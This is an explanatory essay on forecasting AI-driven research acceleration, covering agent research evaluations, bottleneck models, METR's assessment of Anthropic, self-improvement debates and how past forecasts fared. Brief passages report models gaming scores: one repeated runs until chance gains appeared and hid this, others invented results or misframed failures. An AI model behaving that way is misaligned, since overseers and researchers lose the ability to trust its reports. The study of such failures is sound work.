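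Some of the failures have little to do with research. The agents in the shadow evaluations misjudged how much time they had and forgot their instructions. Both of their papers ran past the page limit, so a conference would have rejected them unread. Similar problems appear in other long tasks. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Better general models or scaffolds should reduce these failures. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers and only skimmed the literature, so more general ability has already helped.

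Agents' skill at choosing a research question remains mostly untested, because people chose the question in every project in the table except The AI Scientist's. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents can propose sensible first ideas once they have a question. When those ideas failed, the agents struggled to find equally good ones. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their co-authors think the agents had become locked into their early conclusions. The difference matters for a forecast because a scaffold that makes an agent start afresh might stop it from getting locked in but might not make up for a lack of creativity. The agents could already have started afresh by handing the question to a copy with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

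Knowing when a result is real looks more specific to research. Claude Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO is the clearest example, because people had already shown that the method works. The model got negative results and dropped the method because of them, though a fault in its own version was the more likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra made the reverse error in a pilot experiment for Epoch AI. It capped the tested models' output at a length so short that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

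In programming, a test usually reveals such mistakes, but a research agent has to decide for itself whether an experiment failed because the idea is wrong or because the experiment was bad. If a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting that a good idea works, an agent that tests each idea once and drops those that fail will discard 70% of its good ideas. TasteVal suggests that models interpret results well when feedback is quick and reliable, so the weakness may appear only when feedback is slow or unreliable. Some of the difference may also be due to progress between models, because TasteVal's best performer, Claude Opus 5.5, is newer than the Claude Opus 4.8 that ran the shadow evaluations.

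Whether a model reports its results honestly depends on more than its ability. In the shadow evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In InnovationEval, the same model repeated runs until it got better scores by chance and left this out of its write-up, although it was evidently able to report a failure. The most likely reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave it a number to beat, though the tasks and scaffolds also differed in other ways. METR found an unusually high rate of cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, so the behaviour is not limited to research.

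Other results are more encouraging. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every TasteVal run for scores obtained by breaking the rules and found none among the final submissions of the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the shadow evaluations, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five.

A rising capability score could therefore come with better or worse reporting, depending on how developers train the models and what users reward. A scientist who can trust the write-up can read it and decide what to do next. Otherwise, someone has to go through the code and training records, as Epoch AI's researchers did, before the laboratory can use even a correct result.

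## From capable AI to faster research

Scientists lose part of the time AI saves them when they have to check its code and records before using its results. Forecasts often miss such losses because they don't separate four quantities: what AI can do, what researchers hand over to it, how much time this saves, and how much sooner results arrive. Each can rise without the next one rising. For example, an AI may be able to design a yeast experiment that a biologist still prefers to design. Handing over the design may save the biologist two days, but the paper won't come out any sooner if the incubator is full until next month.

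Benchmarks measure only what AI can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would cover more than capability. The table groups some of them by the quantity they measure and gives a reason for caution about each group.

| Quantity | What to track | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Scores on research tasks; randomised trials that compare people with AI | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
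| What researchers hand over | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI systems have permission to do; the share of research spending that goes on computing and equipment instead of staff | Spending on computing also rises when chips become more expensive |
| How much time this saves | Logs of how researchers spend their hours; staff surveys | People have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI |
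| How much sooner results arrive | The rate at which new models improve | More chips or more staff also speed up progress |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, a company has a problem that would not show up in either number alone. Because some of these data are commercially sensitive, they suggest companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

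### From work handed over to time saved

Scientists use AI much more for some kinds of work than for others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. All of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they probably use AI more than most of their colleagues. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

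The time AI saves people is hard to measure. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second attempt with newer tools gave no reliable answer. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any work without AI. These programmers probably benefit most from AI, so the measured speedup was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. If three agents work for an hour while the programmer is in a meeting, it is unclear how much time each task took.

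Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. METR had expected this difference. When a task takes less time, people do more of it, including work they previously wouldn't have thought worth doing. For example, a researcher might make 30 charts in the time ten used to take without learning three times as much.

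The amount of code a company produces has the same weakness. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, several standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The result depends on the assumption about the code, since an AI that writes 200 lines where a person would write 100 doubles the count without doing any more work.

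### The bottleneck formula

Even an accurate measure of the time saved on some tasks doesn't show how much faster a whole study becomes. Suppose a study takes time T, and AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast without changing the rest. The unchanged part takes (1 − s)T and the faster part takes sT/k. The study therefore speeds up by

T / ((1 − s)T + sT/k) = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose the yeast study takes 20 days, with 16 days of desk work and four of work with the cultures, so s is 0.8. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, it takes 1.6 days and the study takes 5.6, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the desk work took no time, the study would take four days, so the speedup cannot exceed 5, however large k becomes.

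| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, extending that tenfold gain to 95% of the work almost doubles the overall speedup. Making AI a hundred times as fast at the original 80% adds much less. A forecaster therefore needs to know which tasks AI can't yet speed up, even more than how good it is at the tasks it already does.

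The share s is a share of researchers' time, not of tasks. If AI reached level 5 on 80% of the tasks on Epoch AI's list, but those tasks took up only 30% of researchers' time, research could become at most 1.4 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that AI adds no new work. If the biologist spends two days checking the AI's reading and analysis, the study takes 7.6 days instead of 5.6, and the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.6. The biologist might need to check less if the AI were more reliable, but not if it were only faster.

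### Moving money to the slow steps

A laboratory that saves money on desk work can spend it on the steps that hold up its research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this decision. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large number of tasks, each with an output r. For a given state of knowledge, the rate of progress is proportional to

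(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. As it approaches minus infinity, progress comes to depend entirely on the task with the lowest output. At θ = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and the bottleneck is weaker. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to 100. Progress then stays at 1 under the strictest bottleneck but rises to 1.98 under the harmonic mean.

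In Jones's model, people can do every task and machines can do a share γ of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. An AI that does twice as much work per hour as a person but costs three times as much per hour is therefore not used, which is one reason AI may be able to do a task without being used for it. The laboratory then divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

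Let C be the output per dollar of machines on their tasks, compared with that of people. Jones's solution implies that research proceeds faster than it would with people alone by a factor of

((1 − γ) + γC^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ), where ρ = θ/(θ − 1)

With the strictest bottlenecks, ρ is 1 and this becomes the bottleneck formula, with γ in place of s and C in place of k. With weaker bottlenecks, the laboratory gains more because it can partly make up for a scarce input by using more of a plentiful one. For instance, it might run many extra simulations to get more out of each bench experiment. The table shows the results when machines can do 80% of the tasks.

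| Machines' output per dollar, compared with people | Speedup, strictest bottlenecks | Budget spent on people | Speedup, θ = −1 | Budget spent on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 71% | 4.9 | 44% |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 96% | 12.8 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% | 25 | 100% |

As AI gets better at its tasks, the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on the people who do the rest, which reduces the benefit of further improvements in AI. Jones shows that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up progress by 1% times AI's share of the budget. With θ at −1, the speedup is 0.56% when AI is 10 times as productive as people and 0.29% when it is 100 times as productive.

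The upper limit of 5 or 25 depends on θ, which nobody has measured well for any science. The model also makes bottlenecks too easy to remove with money, because it assumes that a laboratory can buy as much as it wants at current prices and that people are equally good at all tasks. Jones defends the fixed prices by noting that research makes up only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for ordinary wages but less so for inputs that only researchers use, such as patients for clinical trials. If every drug company tries to recruit more patients with the same rare disease, the cost of recruiting them will rise.

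The equation also leaves out waiting times. A bigger budget can pay for a second incubator, which lets the biologist test twice as many strains at once, but it can't make the colonies grow faster. Running experiments in parallel produces more results per year, but the first result takes just as long. That is enough if the experiments are independent, but not if each one depends on the last.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

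The most direct evidence on how much sooner results arrive comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

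METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices about how to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
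| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are. Changing those assumptions gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one.

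Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change in the rate. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times if the total speedup is actually 1.4 times. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed.

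The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But METR also found that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. On Epoch AI's scale, this means the acceleration came mostly from assistance, and AI hadn't reached level 5 on the tasks that matter most.

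Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of how quickly training methods are improving and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for a forecast, but readers can't verify it.

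Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them because the details could help competitors speed up. That is plausible, since rivals could use a list of what slows Anthropic down to see what to fix. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

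### What a doubling would imply

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the report matters more than it might appear, because doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. Although she works at METR, she didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument uses the same reasoning about bottlenecks, but backwards:

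1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the progress. If progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as before. Cotra allows for other shares, and for some of the acceleration having other causes, by assuming two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power are equally important, and one can partly replace the other, the rate of new methods rises with the square root of labour. It then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour to find new methods two to three times as fast.
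3. The easiest ideas go first, so a faster pace uses them up sooner, and keeping it up takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

By this she means that each researcher gets ten days of work done every day, which is better than having ten researchers, who would have to coordinate. The estimate is close to the average 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, though METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. These are strong claims. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a fourfold speedup in this sense would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The post considered even this speedup very unlikely for an earlier model.

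The second step depends most on an untested assumption. The square root lets labour replace computing power without limit. With a harmonic mean of the two, unlimited labour could only double the rate of new methods, and tripling it would require more computing power for experiments. If progress really has doubled, either the bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than the harmonic mean implies or Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power. The redacted details of bottlenecks might show which explanation is right.

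Cotra's larger worry is that the speedup could compound, since each better model speeds up work on the next. In a simple extrapolation, this process leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Naam (2026) had argued six weeks earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback is far too weak for this. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In a simple model of the loop, each gain in capability leads, through faster research, to a further gain r times as large. The total, as a multiple of the original gain, is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The process sustains itself only if r reaches 1. If r has to grow five- to tenfold to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11 to 25% to the original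 gain.

Naam expects progress to remain very fast but to need exponentially more resources, because ideas become harder to find. Better AI might then be necessary just to maintain the present pace. Naam's point that the data showed no sign of acceleration looks weaker after METR's report. The rest of the argument could still be right, because a company could double its pace and stay there, whereas Cotra's extrapolation requires the pace to keep rising. If METR repeats the assessment in a year and finds progress at three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in computing power, the loop is much stronger than Naam calculated. If the rate is still about double, that would support Naam.

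These figures all come from well-specified tasks. Even if Anthropic's scores are rising twice as fast, its models may not be improving twice as fast at the open-ended work that agents did badly in the shadow evaluations.

### Where the laboratory sets the pace

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research. A scientist who does 40 hours of work in 33 is working about 1.2 times as fast. Results would arrive that much sooner only if the time saved went into the steps that were delaying them.

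About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. These answers are the scientists' impressions, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

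If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and AI raises the number it generates from 12 to 30, it still tests ten, and its backlog grows by 20 a year instead of two. The laboratory can benefit from the extra ideas by choosing the best ten of 30, but only if somebody can tell which are the best. In the Stanford experiment on research ideas, experts' ratings of untested ideas predicted the later results poorly.

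Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three-quarters for a scientist who saves seven hours. Codreanu notes that the burden varies by field, since a proof is much easier to check than a prediction about a protein.

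Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated how much AI could speed up each part of biomedical research. They divided this research into nine tasks, of which only running experiments is physical. They concluded from a review of published cases that AI available in 2025 could make research about twice as fast. Future AI might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times.

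The highest speedup figures come from comparisons that favour AI. For instance, a literature system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes each, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours, which makes the system 75 to 300 times as fast. If an editor then spends two hours checking an article that would have taken ten hours to write, the speedup is less than fivefold.

Physical steps can limit how much time better models save, as one protein engineering project shows. The project took six months, compared with six to twelve months by earlier methods. Its developers thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Most of the six months therefore went on things like shipping, which a better protein model wouldn't have shortened.

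Even a little unavoidable waiting matters when everything else becomes very fast. Suppose a biomedical project spends 50% of its time on cognitive work, 40% on physical work and 10% waiting for cells to grow. If cognitive work becomes 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast, the project takes 0.5/100 + 0.4/25 + 0.1 = 0.121 of its original time, making it about 8 times as fast. Without the waiting, the same speedups would make it about 43 times as fast.

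Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers. They doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments, but found large gains plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight thought the time scientists need to adopt new tools would be a critical bottleneck. Eight people are too few to represent a whole field, and established researchers may underestimate unfamiliar methods. But their views match what we would expect from the survey, with work on papers speeding up first and experiments lagging.

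### What this does to the forecast

Suppose AI makes 80% of a field's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If AI's speed on that 80% then doubles every four months, after a year that work will be done at 80 times its original speed. Research overall goes from 3.6 to 4.8 times its original speed, so an eightfold improvement in AI makes research only a third faster. A forecaster who assumed research would speed up as much as AI would greatly overestimate progress in that field, even if every prediction about AI itself were correct.

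To predict the pace of research, a forecaster has to find out what will limit it once AI has sped up other steps, and this depends on the field. In AI research, the limit is likely to be computing power for experiments and the judgement to use it well. In the yeast study, it is the incubator and the two or three days colonies need to grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. These limits depend on equipment, money, regulation and biology, which an AI capability index doesn't measure.

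A laboratory can measure some of the inputs to the bottleneck formula itself by recording where the time went in its last five projects, separating work from waiting. It would need to repeat this every year or so, because these shares of time change as AI takes over more of the work.

AI could also speed up research by reducing the number of slow steps needed, even if each step takes as long as before. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however capable AI becomes. But if one in ten candidate drugs succeeds and better predictions raise this to two in ten, developers need half as many trials for each new drug. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the more radical possibility that computer simulations replace biological experiments, because its effects are so hard to predict. Their estimates could prove too low if such simulations become reliable.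 Testing that reliability would still require experiments and trials at the old speed.

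## How earlier forecasts have fared

Between 2023 and 2025, AI researchers, independent forecasters and an AI company predicted when AI would automate research. Enough has happened since to check some of those predictions.

### How to score a forecast

A fair score requires settling a few things before looking at the outcome:

1. Write down the exact wording of the forecast, with any definitions, and the date when the forecaster made it.
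2. Decide what event would settle it and who judges whether that event has happened.
3. If the forecaster later changed the date, score each version.
4. Mark direction, order and date separately, and leave a mark open if the evidence doesn't settle it.

Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that AI would monitor training runs without help by 2025 and choose research questions without help by 2026. If AI first does these things in 2027 and 2030, the prediction was right about direction and order, but its dates were two and four years too early. We can judge Drexler's 2019 report only on direction, because he gave no pace or order.

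METR (2025) asked forecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI R&D tasks by 2027. These forecasts are conditional, so nobody can score them unless AI reaches that level by then.

### What researchers expected

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, 15% of the people the invitation reached (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). About 250 of them gave estimates for each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. The dates below are the years by which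 the combined answers gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible.

The survey's earliest forecast for a research task was 2028, for fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some extra training. Given a one-sentence description, the AI had to download an open language model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark. PostTrainBench sets agents a very similar problem, and Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that by March 2026 they achieved about half the improvement that AI companies' own researchers had. The survey required only some improvement, so AI had met this forecast by then at the latest.

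In the survey, the forecast date for AI to replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference was 2035. Claude Opus 4.5 has since scored 95.5% on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks, but in those tasks the agent gets the original code and only has to get it running and answer questions about the output. This result doesn't show whether AI meets the survey's standard, which was that of a public challenge in reproducing papers.

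Respondents forecast 2042 for a harder task. From a one-sentence research question, the AI had to carry out a study and write a paper that "could be accepted" at a leading conference, with no further human input. The shadow evaluations came close to this setup, and the reviewers rejected both papers. The AI Scientist's successful paper passed review only at a workshop, where standards can be lower. People could also dispute whether a paper "could be accepted", since conference committees often disagree about the same paper.

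The latest date, 2050, was for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI has since proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about 24 years early.

Half of all events should arrive before their 50% dates, so an early arrival doesn't necessarily make a forecast bad. If the chance of success is the same every year, an even chance within five years implies a 29% chance within two and a half, so the early success at fine-tuning is unremarkable. But an even chance within 27 years implies only a 7% chance within the first three, so the mathematical proof was a surprise. Respondents also got the order wrong, expecting AI to write conference papers eight years before it solved such a problem. They may have underestimated how much it helps that a computer can check a proof.

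The survey's broader answers are less useful because they depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues asked. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by certain years, and their answers put an even chance 34 years away. Others gave the years by which this would reach certain probabilities, and their answers put an even chance 17 years away. Opinions about whole jobs also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the typical date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier, at least among respondents who gave years, while the dates for single tasks moved by one year on average. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in late October 2025.

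The eight AI researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 were more successful at predicting the order. All of them expected engineering, such as coding and debugging, to account for most of the automation of AI research over the next five years. They disagreed about the pace:

- Two expected agents to write and run experiments from a description in ordinary language, which might automate half or more of their work.
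- Four expected AI assistants to keep improving but to take over few tasks completely.
- Two expected little effect on research. One of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

The five-year forecast period ends in 2029, but the two optimists already look closest. Agents now do the engineering for studies that last several days, while people still choose the questions. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort the text its research agents produced in 2026. Technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the text. This measure understates planning because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence of who chooses the questions.

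One interviewee also predicted that when an agent reported that a method from a paper didn't work, it would be hard to tell whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. The same problem arose two years later when Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a method already known to work. But the general prediction about the order in which tasks would be automated was fairly safe, because programmers were already using AI to write code in 2024.

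### Forecasts built on trends

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress in detail up to the end of 2027. In it, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. These events aren't due yet, but two of its authors have graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The original estimate would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, but they considered that a worse indicator.

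The scenario predicted that its final stage would start in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that progress would take 32 months, so the final stage would start in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, so the final stage would start in August 2027, and the events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen around December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, although the scenario's main claim is that AI will speed up its own development.

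That speedup received a grade of 17%, much lower than the rest. A co-author told the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they didn't know about METR's experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

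Nine months after the first grading, the speedup from AI appeared to be ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The change from far behind to ahead is partly due to real progress, but it also shows how poorly anyone can measure this speedup. The lead depends on METR's central estimate for a single company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the acceleration were much smaller.

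*OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

According to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, OpenAI had already defined the intern six months earlier as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days, so it did not invent an easy definition at the last moment. But only OpenAI judged whether the system met that definition. In its own data, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't disprove the claim, since human interns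 need supervision too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

OpenAI's success is also weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast by an outsider would be. Altman called the goals the core of the company's research programme, so OpenAI could put people and computing power into making its prediction come true.

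### The results

| Forecast | What it predicted | State in December 2026 | Direction | Order | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI fine-tunes an open model unaided: 50% by 2028 | Done by March 2026 | Right | Right: expected first | Reasonable |
| The same | AI replicates a conference study: 50% by 2035 | AI reruns published code; full task unsettled | Right | Open | Open |
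| The same | AI does a study and writes a conference paper: 50% by 2042 | Reviewers rejected both papers in the closest test | Right | Wrong: expected before the maths problem | Open |
| The same | AI solves a long-standing maths problem: 50% by 2050 | Done in 2026 | Right | Wrong: expected last | About 24 years too late |
| Owen's interviewees, 2024 | Engineering accounts for most automation until 2029 | Agents do much of the engineering; people set directions | Right | Right so far | The two optimists are closest |
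| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI automates all coding, then reaches superintelligence, during 2027 | Not due; progress at about 75% of the predicted pace in July | Right | Open | Probably too early, unless progress speeds up |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A research intern by September 2026, a full researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI says it has the intern | Right | Open | On time, by OpenAI's own judgement |

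Every forecast gets the direction right, so direction doesn't help readers choose between forecasters. Even the most sceptical of Owen's interviewees expected AI tools to improve. The forecasts differ in the order of automation and, most of all, in the dates.

### What forecasters expect now

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI R&D happening without human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. He argues that AI can already do much of the engineering, and that most progress in AI comes from engineering rather than brilliant ideas. He doesn't expect it in 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency.

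His essay defines the event in two ways. At the start, it describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, it describes a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". A model that can run the whole training process from a recipe written by people might meet the second definition but not the first. Companies may also never let a leading model try this alone, in which case people would have to judge whether it could have succeeded.

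Even with a clear definition, one result would be weak evidence of Clark's accuracy. Forecasts are commonly measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Clark's 60% forecast will score 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Only a long series of forecasts could show that Clark does better than answering 50% every time.

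In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to automate months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. They say METR's time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, so at that rate the horizon would reach almost four working years by June 2028. Because they forecast projects of only several months, their estimate leaves room for slower growth or a success rate above 50%, but it doesn't address the fact that real projects are less well specified than METR's tasks. They also report that AI did 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale rather than level 5.

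The *AI 2027* forecasts have changed several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, the whole *AI 2027* team expected a more demanding milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown: the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

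Some of these changes came from data and some from judgement. In the spring, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

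They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how long the extra speed (the speedup minus one) takes to double. For example, if programmers work twice as fast with AI and the extra speed doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after six months and five times as fast after a year. The speedup is closer to what the forecast is about than a time horizon is, but it is much harder to measure.

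These forecasts are less independent than they look. Clark is one of Chan's co-authors, and all three groups rely on METR's time horizons. If those horizons overstate progress on real research, all the forecasts will be too early.

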